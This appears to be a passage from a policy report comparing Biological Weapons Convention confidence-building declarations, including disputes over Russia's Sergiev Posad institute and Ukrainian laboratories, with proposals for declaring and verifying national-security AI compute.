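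Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who also wrote the 2016 paper, wrote the fullest history of the Soviet programme, and they were less certain than the department is now. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, quotes them as calling the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". They thought it possible that Russia kept parts of an offensive programme. They also wrote that things might be better than feared, since no outsider knew what had happened in three military institutes since 1992.

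### The building work at Sergiev Posad

One of those institutes is at Sergiev Posad, north-east of Moscow, where Soviet scientists tried to turn the viruses that cause smallpox and Ebola into weapons. It belongs to the defence ministry's 48th Central Scientific Research Institute. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, foreign visitors never got into this site or two other defence ministry sites during the 1990s.

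*Satellite images show major expansion at Russian site with secret bioweapons past* (Warrick and Ley, 2024), a Washington Post article, reports that construction at the site began a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Commercial images from the next two years show crews renovating the old laboratory and starting ten new buildings, with more than 250,000 square feet (about 23,000 square metres) of space. That is about 17 times the laboratory space of the German institute in Munich, though the Russian figure covers entire buildings.

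Experts who studied the images thought several of the buildings were high-containment laboratories. They pointed to dozens of air-handling units on the roofs, layouts that suggest partitioned laboratories, heavier security and what seems to be a power plant. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images show unusual expansion at closed Soviet biolaboratory near Sergiev Posad* adds that four of the buildings have the unusual amount of air-handling equipment. Photographs from April and May 2023 show a tunnel under construction between the power plant and the laboratory. Pictures taken before one building had its roof show small separate compartments of the kind that maximum containment requires.

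The images are good evidence that Russia is building laboratories for very dangerous microbes. They do not show which microbes the laboratories will handle, in what quantities or for what purpose, since defensive and offensive work need the same air filters and sealed rooms. NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary on the Post's report, makes this point but still calls the expansion dangerous, because the war raises the risk of both an accident and deliberate use.

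Russia has discussed the work publicly. In April 2024 the head of the institute, Sergey Borisevich, told the defence ministry's newspaper that the site was the backbone of the country's biological defence system and would create medical means to protect troops and the population. Russia denies the American allegation of an offensive programme, as a report republished by The Geopost notes.

The interview is more useful than the images for judging Russia's returns. If the Sergiev Posad institute is the backbone of Russian biodefence, a substantial proportion of its resources goes on biodefence, and Russia must file a separate facility sheet for it. The U.S. State Department says that Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence programmes and has never revealed any of its defence ministry sites. If so, Russia has left the institute out of its returns, and can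 only have done so deliberately.

The word "never" should be read with some caution, because "nothing new to declare" refers to an earlier return, and the text of that return needs to be checked. Russia acknowledged some of the Soviet offensive programme in 1992, and since it left out Biopreparat, most of what it acknowledged must have been the military part. It could have done so without naming any institute. The institute could also appear under another name. The U.S. Treasury Department, which has sanctioned it, lists aliases such as "Zagorsk Institute" and "The Virology Center", so a reader who searched an old return for "Sergiev Posad" could miss it.

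Other states parties could quickly settle whether the American claim is true by reading Russia's returns. None seems to have publicly contradicted it, which counts slightly in its favour, although few officials read other countries' returns.

Russia could more easily defend omitting only the new buildings. The form covers facilities and the work in them, not construction, so a laboratory that is still an empty shell arguably need not be declared. That argument fails for the old laboratory on the same site if biodefence research was already under way there. According to NTI, Russian officials said in October 2014 that military laboratories had developed experimental Ebola vaccines. Russia can't easily maintain that it has had nothing new to declare after announcing such results to the press.

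Russia more often responds by calling for the forms to cover military biological work abroad, as it also does in a statement that Embassy Life reproduces. Whatever its merits, that proposal does not address questions about laboratories near Moscow.

According to prm.ua's *Russia created a secret biolaboratory complex on an island* (2026), Ukraine's military intelligence service also accused Russia in August 2026 of setting up a secret biological complex in the Tver region, north-west of Moscow. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an obvious motive to make the accusation. The claim deserves little weight until somebody publishes images or documents that outsiders can examine, as they could for Sergiev Posad.

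### How the omissions came to light

| What was missing or wrong | How it came to light | Most likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet weapons programme, 1987–91 | Intelligence, then a defector | Deliberate omission |
| Biopreparat and other gaps in Russia's 1992 Form F | Defectors | Deliberate omission |
| South Africa's Project Coast | Foreign intelligence, then testimony at home | Lie |
| American projects | Journalists | Deliberate omission, partly a disputed reading |
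| China's alleged past programme | American government assessment | Lie or deliberate omission, if the assessment is right |
| China's marine toxin research | American government assessment | Disputed reading |
| Iran's "defensive studies" | Iran's own returns | Disputed reading |
| Sergiev Posad | Satellite images and a Russian interview | Deliberate omission, if the American account of the returns is right |
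| British wartime experiments on animal diseases | Britain's own later return | Honest mistake |

Only the Iranian and British entries came to light through the forms, and in both cases the state volunteered the information. In the other cases, people already knew something about the work from other sources when they checked the return and found that the work was missing from it.

The outside sources were slow and depended heavily on luck. Pasechnik defected 16 years after Brezhnev's decree, and if he had stayed in Leningrad, Western governments might have gone on underestimating the programme until the Soviet Union collapsed. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the programme's full size became known only with the defections of 1989 and 1992, although it involved nearly 50 scientific institutes and production plants as well as five military ones. The American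 projects became public because officials talked to reporters, which is much less likely to happen in Russia, China or North Korea. Satellites can photograph sites in any country, but the images of Sergiev Posad would have shown little if Russia had put the new laboratories inside existing buildings.

The table also leaves out undiscovered omissions and any that governments have settled privately. It probably overrepresents large programmes and open societies. A small project in a closed country, run by a few dozen people in an ordinary-looking laboratory, would be the hardest to discover by any of these routes.

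## What a declaration shows when nobody checks it

An unchecked return may still be useful evidence, even though several governments filed on time while hiding weapons work. Dishonest states may file less often than honest ones, or less convincingly. A return should reassure other governments only if a state that is violating the convention is less likely to file a convincing one than a state that is complying. If both are equally likely to do so, the return should not change how suspicious other governments are.

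### How much a return should lower suspicion

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect might be. In it, 100 of 1,000 states (10%) are secretly violating the ban. Compliant states file a convincing return with probability 0.6, since many honest governments lack the staff or the interest. Violators file one with probability 0.5, because some of them would rather stay silent than put a lie in writing.

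On these assumptions, 540 of the 900 compliers and 50 of the 100 violators file a return. A state that files therefore has about an 8.5% chance (50 in 590) of being a violator. The other 410 states are 360 compliers and 50 violators, so a state that doesn't file has about a 12% chance of being a violator.

Readers may also have outside evidence, such as satellite images or a defector's account. Suppose this evidence exposes half of the violators' returns as false and never makes a complier's return look false. That removes 25 violators from the 590 states that filed, leaving 565 states, of which 25 are violators. The chance that a state with an unchallenged return is a violator therefore falls to about 4.4%.

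| Invented example | Violators | Compliers | Chance that a state in this group is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| States that file | 50 | 540 | 8.5% |
| States that do not file | 50 | 360 | 12.2% |
| States that file and face no challenge | 25 | 540 | 4.4% |

The calculation applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The reader multiplies the odds that a state is a violator, here 1 to 9, by the violators' filing rate divided by the compliers' filing rate. That gives odds of 5 to 54, or 8.5%. Only the ratio of the two rates matters. If violators also filed with probability 0.6, the figure would stay at 10%. If they filed with probability 0.8, it would rise to about 13%, and a return ought to make readers more suspicious.

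That last case is conceivable, because filing takes little effort and a government with something to hide has a motive to look cooperative, as the Soviet Union's perfect filing record suggests. Of the two states that the United States says have offensive programmes, Russia files every year and North Korea has filed nothing since 1990. Two disputed cases are too few to estimate how often states with such programmes file.

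Most of the fall from 10% to 4.4% comes from the outside evidence, but the return also contributes because it contains specific claims that the evidence can contradict. A photograph of a new high-containment laboratory proves little by itself, but it is hard for a government to explain if it has declared no such laboratory.

The assumption that nobody wrongly accuses a complier is generous. If outside evidence also seemed to contradict 5% of the compliers' returns, 27 honest states would be challenged along with the 25 violators, and a challenged return would be slightly more likely to be honest than false. Readers would have to look at the evidence and at who was making the accusation.

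### Why outside evidence is hard to get

Biology is a poor subject for this kind of checking. Inspectors of nuclear and chemical plants can use a material balance, in which they measure what goes into a process and what comes out, and ask about anything missing. CBW Events points out that this is hard to do with living organisms, because they reproduce and die. A culture of bacteria that doubles every half hour grows about a million-fold in ten hours. A laboratory could therefore declare one small vial, show it to a visitor and still produce a large batch the following week. It could also destroy the batch and keep the vial. (AI chips do not multiply, which is one reason why data centres may be easier to check.)

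The other difficulty is that modern methods allow researchers to do on a small scale what once required large-scale production of dangerous microbes, as experts told Shearer and colleagues. The experts thought that staff numbers and floor area, which take up much of the biodefence form, may therefore be a weaker guide than before to which laboratories a state could turn to weapons work. Much sensitive research also needs only ordinary or moderately high containment, so the laboratory may have none of the rooftop machinery that analysts spotted at Sergiev Posad. An arsenal for a war would still need production equipment and weapons, which are easier to find, but a small programme for assassinations or sabotage might never produce anything visible to a satellite.

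Guthrie notes that doubling the money spent on verification does not double confidence. States parties also have no agreed list of what they would want to verify, such as laboratories, other facilities or stocks of microbes.

Even good outside evidence is useless if nobody compares it with the returns. The Implementation Support Unit has no mandate to compare them, and governments that read returns at all tend to choose those of their neighbours or of states they already suspect. If governments in the invented example compared only one return in five with outside evidence, they would expose five violators instead of 25, and an unchallenged return would lower suspicion only to 7.7%, because most unchallenged returns would never have been checked.

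Language adds to the problem. One of the experts recalled an estimate that human translation of all the returns would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the convention's annual budget. The new platform's machine translation works only for public returns because it relies on an outside company's software.

Shearer and colleagues suggest that a central team could summarise each year's returns, record changes and map the declared facilities. The team could be based in the ISU, among the states parties or in a university. Governments that saw this as an audit might stop filing. The remaining returns would become more informative if those that stopped were mainly violators, but less informative if they were mainly small, honest states afraid of making mistakes. Fewer honest states would probably stop filing if the team began with friendly requests for clarification.

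### Benefits beyond reassurance

A declaration can be useful even if it hardly changes anyone's estimate of whether a state is cheating, partly because it gives other governments a baseline. If a laboratory reports about 65 staff for years and then reports 200, they can see the change and ask what the new people do. This works only if officials update the figures each year. Even then, a state could expand slowly enough to avoid attention, or put the new staff in a laboratory it has not declared.

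A written declaration can also be found to be false later, so lying in one should be riskier. A government that has ticked "nothing to declare" cannot easily say later that nobody asked. But other governments have to be willing to raise the matter, and South Africa's declaration shows that they may not be. Rappert and Gould (2014), in *Biological Weapons Convention: Confidence, the Prohibition and Learning from the Past*, found that South Africa had still not declared the offensive part of Project Coast, even though a truth commission, a criminal trial and a 300-page UN-backed report had already described the project in public.

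Rappert and Gould also searched BWC meeting records from 2007 to 2012 and found little, if any, discussion of the gap. The people they interviewed guessed that between 1% and just under 10% of delegates knew about the old programme. Some doubted that it counted as "offensive", since its main targets were the government's domestic opponents. Others thought it no longer mattered. South Africa had by then been an active and respected member of the convention for years, and correcting the return might have been embarrassing. Still, a declaration requirement does very little to deter false statements if one can stand for two decades without visible consequences for the state that made it.

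Returns also give governments a reason to ask questions. A diplomat can more easily ask about a line in a document than open a conversation by voicing a suspicion. A few delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they had privately followed up on returns with other governments, but this seems to be rare. Private questions also help only the state that asks, because other states do not hear the answer.

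The most dependable benefit, which many delegations report, is that governments learn more about their own laboratories and agencies. This helps them comply with Article IV, which requires each state to prevent biological weapons work anywhere on its territory, including in private laboratories. A government can hardly do that without knowing where the laboratories are. But the benefit depends on the armed forces reporting truthfully to the foreign ministry.

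### False assurance, selective disclosure and propaganda

Critics worry that a return may reassure people more than it should. In the invented example, a return should lower a reader's suspicion only from 10% to 8.5%, but a careless reader might treat it as proof of compliance and stop looking.

There is little evidence that specialists have made this mistake. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention before the first exchange, and did not withdraw the charge when the Soviet returns arrived. Rappert and Gould concluded that something other than South Africa's declaration must have been creating confidence in the country. If governments do not base their trust on returns, a false one cannot mislead them much. The danger is probably greater for ministers, members of parliament and journalists, who may hear only that a country "has submitted its declaration".

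Selective disclosure seems a more serious problem. Several experts interviewed by Shearer and colleagues thought that states share only what they want to share, and did not expect them to include anything incriminating or anything that others could not already find elsewhere. If so, states that violate the convention and states that comply with it would declare much the same public facts, and the ratio in the calculation would be close to one. Readers can also find some of these facts sooner elsewhere, since databases list scientific papers and online services report disease outbreaks within days. Declaring known facts still has some value, because a government can't easily disown them later, but it reveals little about the work that other governments worry about most.

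Some governments also fear that hostile states will use their returns for propaganda. At a BWC meeting in April 2022, according to CBW Events, China contrasted an American document that counted 26 supported laboratories in Ukraine with another American document. Agencies can easily produce different totals, for example if one counts buildings and another counts institutes, but a mismatch looks suspicious to an already hostile reader. One expert told Shearer and colleagues that they would like to see information about military biological work abroad, but feared that others would twist it for disinformation.

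This is a good reason to check figures before publishing them, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, because a hostile government can exploit missing information just as much as errors. Russia exploited missing information in 2022.

### Substitutes for verification

The convention has no inspectorate, and the protocol that would have created one failed in 2001. States parties and outside researchers have tried three weaker ways to check what governments declare.

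Declarations can be cross-checked using only published material. In 2006 Nicolas Isla, working at a research centre in Hamburg, did this for declarations of past offensive programmes, including those of Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. According to Rappert and Gould, Isla divided each programme into activities such as research, testing, production and military doctrine, and graded how open the state had been about each. The lowest grade meant that information was missing or seemed to contradict open sources.

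Isla found that states that had long and actively supported the convention did not necessarily give a full account of their past. This is a reason not to trust a declaration just because of who made it. Comparing declarations with other sources works better for old programmes, which have archives, trials and retired scientists, than for current ones, and better for open countries than for closed ones. A state with no free press and no public archives might show no contradictions only because there was nothing to compare its declaration with.

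**Visits and peer review.** In a peer review, a government invites experts from other states to examine and comment on its work. Other governments should learn more from an invitation than from a form, because a violator risks very little by filing a false form but takes a real risk by letting foreign scientists question its staff and look around its laboratories. Violators should therefore be much less likely than compliant states to offer a visit. The host still chooses the site and the date, as Germany did in Munich, so a violator could show visitors a laboratory that does only permitted work and keep them out of the others.

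A peer-review visit to a laboratory in Georgia may have reassured undecided governments, but it did not persuade Russia, the accuser. Russia had alleged for years that the Lugar Center, an American-funded public health laboratory near Tbilisi, was conducting weapons research. Georgia opened the centre to the visit, and in December 2018 Georgia and Germany submitted a paper about it to the BWC's members. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, reports that Russian disinformation then also targeted Georgia's efforts at transparency. In March 2022 Russia's ambassador to the UN was still calling the centre "infamous".

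Some delegations value such visits for another reason, as a way to try out methods that a future verification system might use.

Under Article V, states parties can raise a problem with one another privately, by diplomatic note or in a meeting. Review conferences have added a formal consultative meeting, which any state party can request. Cuba was the first to request one. In late 1996 it found an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, and blamed an American anti-drug spraying aircraft that had flown over the island that October. The United States denied this. Cuba was not satisfied, and states parties met in August 1997.

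Each side had only part of one day to present its case. Twelve states then sent written observations, and in December the British chair reported that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion". The chair blamed the technical complexity of the subject and the time that had passed. Zanders doubts that more time or expertise would have helped, because a conclusion needed the consent of every participant, including Cuba and the United States. A genetic analysis of the insects might have shown where they came from, but the United States did not seek one.

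The procedure is also improvised. UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* notes that these meetings have no budget, that the UN's disarmament calendar has little room for them, and that it is unclear who should chair them. A state is therefore unlikely to get a quick answer about a laboratory this way.

### The 2022 dispute over laboratories in Ukraine

Russia requested the second formal meeting, over its accusation that the United States and Ukraine were doing military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The dispute is a good test of whether returns help, because all three governments filed every year. Ukraine also published its returns, but Russia did not, according to *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), a briefing written for the meeting.

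UN officials tried to use the returns to calm the dispute. On 11 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programmes (Nakamitsu, 2022, *High Representative's briefing to the Security Council*). She added that Russia's and Ukraine's returns were available to all states parties "for the purposes of transparency and re-assurance", but said it was up to the states parties to judge whether anyone was complying.

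Russia replied a week later at the UN Security Council. In the meeting record, *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), Ambassador Vasily Nebenzia argued that the United States and Ukraine had deliberately left several projects out of their returns since 2016, including studies of diseases that birds and bats might spread. According to Zanders, Russia also dismissed the UN's assessment, saying that the UN relied on Ukraine's returns and could not verify them. Russia was treating omissions from the returns as evidence of guilt while giving no weight to what the returns did declare.

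Both arguments contain some truth. An unverified return is weak evidence, as the invented example shows. The projects may also have been missing from the returns, since a laboratory that one state funds and another owns can fall outside both states' forms. But an undeclared project is not necessarily a weapons project. Studying how birds spread influenza is normal public health research, and the rules may not have required either government to list these projects.

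In *Questions to the United States regarding compliance* (2022), a paper for the consultative meeting, Russia complained that American declarations left out work abroad and that the United States had not properly answered Russia's earlier questions. It concluded that this secrecy confirmed its claims. Silence can justify some extra suspicion, but in the invented example it raises the probability only from 10% to 12%.

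Russia made little use of private consultation before calling the formal meeting. It sent the United States a list of questions on 13 June 2022 and asked for a reply within ten days. The United States replied by the deadline, saying that the attached documents were nearly unreadable and promising a full response within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia refused and requested the meeting on 29 June. It seems not to have consulted Ukraine.

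The main session took place in private from 5 to 9 September. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, lists the four subjects on which Russia concentrated. A return would have helped very little with any of them:

- An American patent described a drone that would release infected mosquitoes. States do not report patents on the forms, and a patent does not show that a government has built the device.
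- Ukrainian laboratories kept collections of microbes that Russia considered too large for the country's health needs. Russia's paper counted 422 storage units of cholera and 32 of anthrax at an institute in Odesa. The biodefence form does not ask for amounts, and a public health institute might not appear on it at all.
- Russia said that a Turkish-made drone could carry equipment to spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. The forms do not cover drones or sprayers.
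- The Pentagon paid for work in Ukrainian laboratories under a programme to reduce biological threats. This is the one subject that a fuller return might have clarified, and American documents already described much of the work.

Lentzos then sorts the participants by their public positions. Only Russia alleged a violation. Eight states, including China and Iran, supported its use of the procedure or thought the United States and Ukraine had questions to answer. Another 42 rejected the allegations, 12 took no side and 25 said nothing in public. The 42 included the EU's members and other states that joined its statement, so the count does not represent 42 separate investigations of the evidence. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records that participants reached no consensus on the outcome.

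Probably no answer would have satisfied Russia. The United States later complained that on the first day, before the American and Ukrainian presentation began, Russian delegates were already circulating a draft statement saying that the two countries had failed to answer. Zanders adds that Russia kept raising new points during the meeting. In 1972 the legal scholar Jozef Goldblat had predicted this weakness in direct consultation, which he called "redundant" between friendly states and "inoperative" between countries at war. Returns largely share this weakness. With the filing rates in the invented example, a government that was 80% sure of a violation should still be 77% sure after reading a return.

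The returns may have had a small, indirect effect on governments that were less committed. Russia took its complaint to the Security Council, which in November rejected its proposal for an investigation. Zanders thinks the UN's repeated statements that it knew of no weapons programme in Ukraine strongly influenced the Council's non-permanent members. If those statements rested partly on Ukraine's returns, as Russia claimed, the returns helped Ukraine a little. But the UN had also said it had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate, so its statements meant only that nobody had brought it convincing evidence.

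More detailed returns would probably not have changed much. Many of the papers that Russia presented as captured secrets had been on public websites for years, including the website of the American embassy in Kyiv. Congress had discussed the funding in open hearings, and scientists had published results. A complete list of the projects in the American and Ukrainian returns would have removed one of Russia's arguments and might have helped some of the 37 states that took no side or stayed silent, but it would not have shown what was in the laboratories' freezers.

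Several of the 12 neutral states said that a verification procedure would have resolved the questions. It would have helped most if inspectors had visited before the war. By the autumn of 2022, Russia had held some of the sites for months, so inspectors could not have known whether anyone had tampered with them. Russia proposed a commission drawn from Security Council members, with less than a month to organise itself, investigate and report. The proposal gave Ukraine no seat on the commission, though inspectors could not have entered the country without its consent.

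## Proposals for declaring national-security AI compute

No international body yet collects declarations of military or civilian AI compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation. Researchers rather than governments have written most of them. The proposals usually start with each state declaring what it has, as the BWC's members began doing in 1987, but then add inspectors, cameras or monitoring devices.

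### From a national total to a list of workloads

A compute declaration needs a common unit, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the H100-equivalent. The H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for AI. A chip three times as fast counts as three H100-equivalents.

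Suppose that a state's armed forces and intelligence agencies have 60,000 H100-equivalents between them. The state could declare this at four levels of detail.

| Level | What the invented state declares | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| National total | 60,000 H100-equivalents | The rough scale of the effort and, after a few years, its growth |
| List of sites | Two large sites and their locations | Where to point satellites, spies or missiles |
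| Chips per site | 40,000 at one site, 12,000 at the other, 8,000 elsewhere | How large a model each site could train, and how fast |
| Workloads | The models trained and run, with their data and code | What the agencies are working on, and perhaps how to copy or defeat it |

The national total reveals the least, especially if the state gives a range such as 50,000 to 100,000 chips. It also leaves out how concentrated the chips are. An owner could train a large model with 60,000 chips in one building, but would find that much harder if the chips were scattered over 600 bases.

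A good deal about what a site's owner could do can be inferred from the number of chips there. Under Scher and colleagues' somewhat optimistic assumptions about chip speed, 40,000 H100s could perform 4 × 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, roughly as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train R1, one of the leading models of early 2025. But the chip count would not show whether the site had been used to train such a model, run thousands of copies of an existing one, or forecast the weather all year.

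A good declaration would also include the size of the largest linked cluster. Chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips running a finished one, so slow connections make a cluster much less useful for training. The size of the largest cluster may still understate what an owner can do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect better distributed training methods to let separate data centres work as one. If that happens, the national total would matter more than any single site.

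### Why ownership gives less away than use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides compute declarations into two kinds. An ownership declaration covers the large clusters an organisation has, which corresponds to the first three levels in the table. A use declaration covers what the organisation did with those clusters, and would include the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

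They treat the two differently because a use declaration contains the most valuable things an AI company owns, such as model weights, which a thief could copy to get the whole model. A competitor who learns that a company owns 40,000 chips has nothing to copy. Baker and colleagues would therefore have states report and check workloads only through technology that protects the contents. One option is a small cluster whose security both sides have confirmed. It could take in a great deal of information but release only a brief result, such as "compliant".

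This argument is mainly about commercial secrets and only partly applies to governments. Military workloads are probably even more sensitive than commercial ones, since they could reveal which targets an air force is studying or which foreign networks an intelligence agency is trying to enter. But ownership is also more sensitive for these agencies. Companies often advertise their data centres, whereas an intelligence agency may not want anyone to know that it rents a floor in one.

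Public sources already reveal some of what states would declare. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It had located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. Declaring that a site of this size exists would therefore reveal little, but declaring a smaller site, or naming the agency that uses a commercial one, would reveal more.

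The obvious military objection is that declaring sites would give adversaries a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that deterrence and physical protection can reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues cite the 1991 START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which came with a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams.

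START I is a useful precedent because it shows that rivals can exchange the locations of highly sensitive sites if both do so and neither publishes the list. The comparison is imperfect because missile silos were built to survive an attack, while data centres depend on power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to protect. The treaty also let each side inspect the other, so neither had to rely on the list alone.

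*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a broader precedent. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Those facilities are mostly civilian, so their disclosure is weak evidence of what an intelligence agency would accept. The paper's account of inspections under New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, is more relevant. The host opened the front end of a missile but laid a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Inspectors could presumably count chips in a similar way, without learning what the chips were doing.

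### Do any proposals rely on declarations alone?

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of where chips are, and five include reports on how owners use them. All eight include some check or control beyond declarations, such as on-site inspectors, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, or a remote switch that disables the chips. The comparison covers only technical feasibility and leaves out objections based on sovereignty, so it does not show which proposals a defence ministry might accept.

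Baker and colleagues explain why a declaration would not be enough to enforce limits on AI. Somebody would have to check four things:

- whether the declared work is what the chips really did;
- whether that work follows the agreed rules;
- whether the declared clusters also did undeclared work;
- whether there are clusters that nobody declared.

A state that wanted to cheat would choose whichever of these was checked least well, so strong monitoring of declared sites achieves little if hidden ones are easy to build. The framework applies to any organisation with large-scale compute, defined as thousands of advanced chips, so a military cluster of that size would have to be declared like a commercial one.

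### The draft agreement against superintelligence

The most detailed treatment of military sites is in a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute, an American non-profit, regards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, as a threat to human survival. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban the largest training runs until developers could make superintelligence safely.

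Under the draft, any set of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could enter. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of the location, type, number and connections of its chips, with serial numbers where available. It would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and update the register at least every 90 days, whereas BWC returns are due once a year.

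The treaty would not exempt the armed forces, but it could allow them lighter monitoring. At sites that matter for national security, the treaty's technical body could rely more on automated devices and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues recognise that some military and intelligence agencies would want no monitoring at all. The threshold is so low that it would also cover military computers that aren't used for AI, and inspectors would still need some way to confirm that they aren't.

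Lighter monitoring of sensitive sites would make the treaty easier for governments to accept, although Scher and colleagues warn that other states might think it unfair. It would also give governments a reason to put forbidden work in the sites they could most plausibly call sensitive. The draft leaves the details to the technical body, whose decisions the United States and China could each veto, which would probably reassure their defence ministries more than anyone else.

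Scher and colleagues rejected the idea of having owners submit their chips voluntarily because they expected China and the United States each to assume the other was hiding chips. This objection is strong if the purpose is to enforce a ban that one hidden cluster could defeat, but weaker if the exchange has a smaller aim, such as preventing one side from mistaking a new data centre for something worse.

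Their own appendix includes such an exchange in a hypothetical path towards the full treaty. The United States and China would begin with limited declarations about chips and research. They would then confidentially disclose, each year, the purpose and capabilities of each of their "high-consequence AI systems", the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of the data centres. Model weights and algorithms would stay secret. Other countries could later volunteer how many data centres and large models they had above agreed thresholds.

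This early stage is the closest of these proposals to the CBMs, and Scher and colleagues mention the BWC's measures elsewhere as an example of strengthening a treaty without amending it. They describe the path as one possible scenario, not a recommendation. The outline has no separate rule for military systems, though a list of "high-consequence" systems would probably have to include them. In a separate list of steps that governments could take today, they make a smaller proposal that countries with sizable AI capabilities share the locations of their large data centres.

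### Keeping AI chips off military bases

Scher and Thiergart's survey describes a simple way to track chips that needs no new technology. States would report which data centres hold AI chips, count the chips and keep a register. Inspectors would then visit to check that a random sample of the registered chips is there, and cameras could show whether any were removed. Scher and Thiergart think states could set up the register itself in less than a year.

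They advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because an inspector who came to count chips might see other secrets. They would also separate AI chips from other computers, because inspectors might use a building's electricity consumption as a clue to what its chips are doing, and other machines that use a lot of power would make the reading harder to interpret.

The advice makes sense, but following it would be expensive for the agencies concerned, because a base already has guards, fences and secure networks, and a separate site would need its own. A separate site would also be more conspicuous. But it would let a government allow inspectors to count its military chips without letting them onto an air base. Separation would protect only secrets outside the data centre, not the work on the chips. Governments would also have to decide early, since moving a large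 cluster once it is running would be slow and expensive.

### Hardware that reports from closed sites

Another approach is to have the hardware report only one or two agreed facts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small security processor attached to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor would monitor the chip and could issue a statement that others could verify, for example that the site had not trained a model above a certain size.

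Aarne and Petrie suggest using these devices in government and even military data centres. Each site could stay disconnected from all outside networks, and only short statements of compliance would leave it. This probably suits military secrecy better than the other proposals, because other states would learn the agreed fact without seeing the models or data.

It would be difficult to get rivals to trust the same device, because each would worry that the other had built in a hidden weakness to steal secrets or fake the statements. Aarne and Petrie propose that states design the device together, or that each bloc build its own security processor for it, with the device locking itself if the two processors disagree. They also propose testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one in every thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch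 of 1,000 tampered devices. All of this would take years, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the international proposals depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist in a good enough form.

The devices also reveal nothing about a data centre that does not have them. Aarne and Petrie think a census could find most existing chips, because fairly few companies own the great majority. But they concede it would be hard to prove that a government had no secret data centres, partly because the government might get companies to falsify their records. They would therefore combine the devices with a register, random inspections and the work of intelligence agencies.

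They also describe a less formal use that needs no treaty. A developer could verify a particular claim about its work as a confidence-building measure, others might do the same, and the practice could grow into an agreement. If only a few devices were available, developers could use them just to test finished models. A military version would differ from the BWC's exchange because a state's first statement would already come with evidence.

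*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world, to avoid having to trust a device on every chip. Equipment there would record the time of all traffic and a hash of it, which is a short code calculated from the data that would change if the data did. If others later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared workloads matched the record. The method could expose undeclared work in a declared data centre, but the paper does not cover undeclared data centres.

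### Is compute the right thing to count?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) deals with armed forces more directly. It calls for several parties to verify military AI, which its developers now check themselves, and for a shared system to monitor the compute that participating countries use to develop it. The case for limiting military compute depends on the hypothesis that the amount of compute tracks certain risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally, which the paper says research has yet to confirm.

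A compute declaration might miss some AI weapons, so it should not be presented as a declaration of them. Baker and colleagues point out that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. The software that guides a drone to its target might need very little compute, and a country could build thousands of such drones without owning a cluster large enough to declare. A compute declaration would be more informative about large general-purpose models, which an agency might use to find weaknesses in foreign networks, analyse intercepted messages or plan operations.

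### What governments have agreed so far

By early December 2026 governments had begun to make political commitments on AI, but none of the reported terms required a state to declare its compute. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with companies on 29 September, is voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These terms cover how companies manage their own AI, not what the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies own.

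The United States and China have gone a little further towards exchanging information. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, after a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. An incident channel is closer to the BWC's Article V, under which states consult about problems, than to its yearly declarations. It lets the two governments talk after something has gone wrong, but neither learns from it what compute the other normally has.

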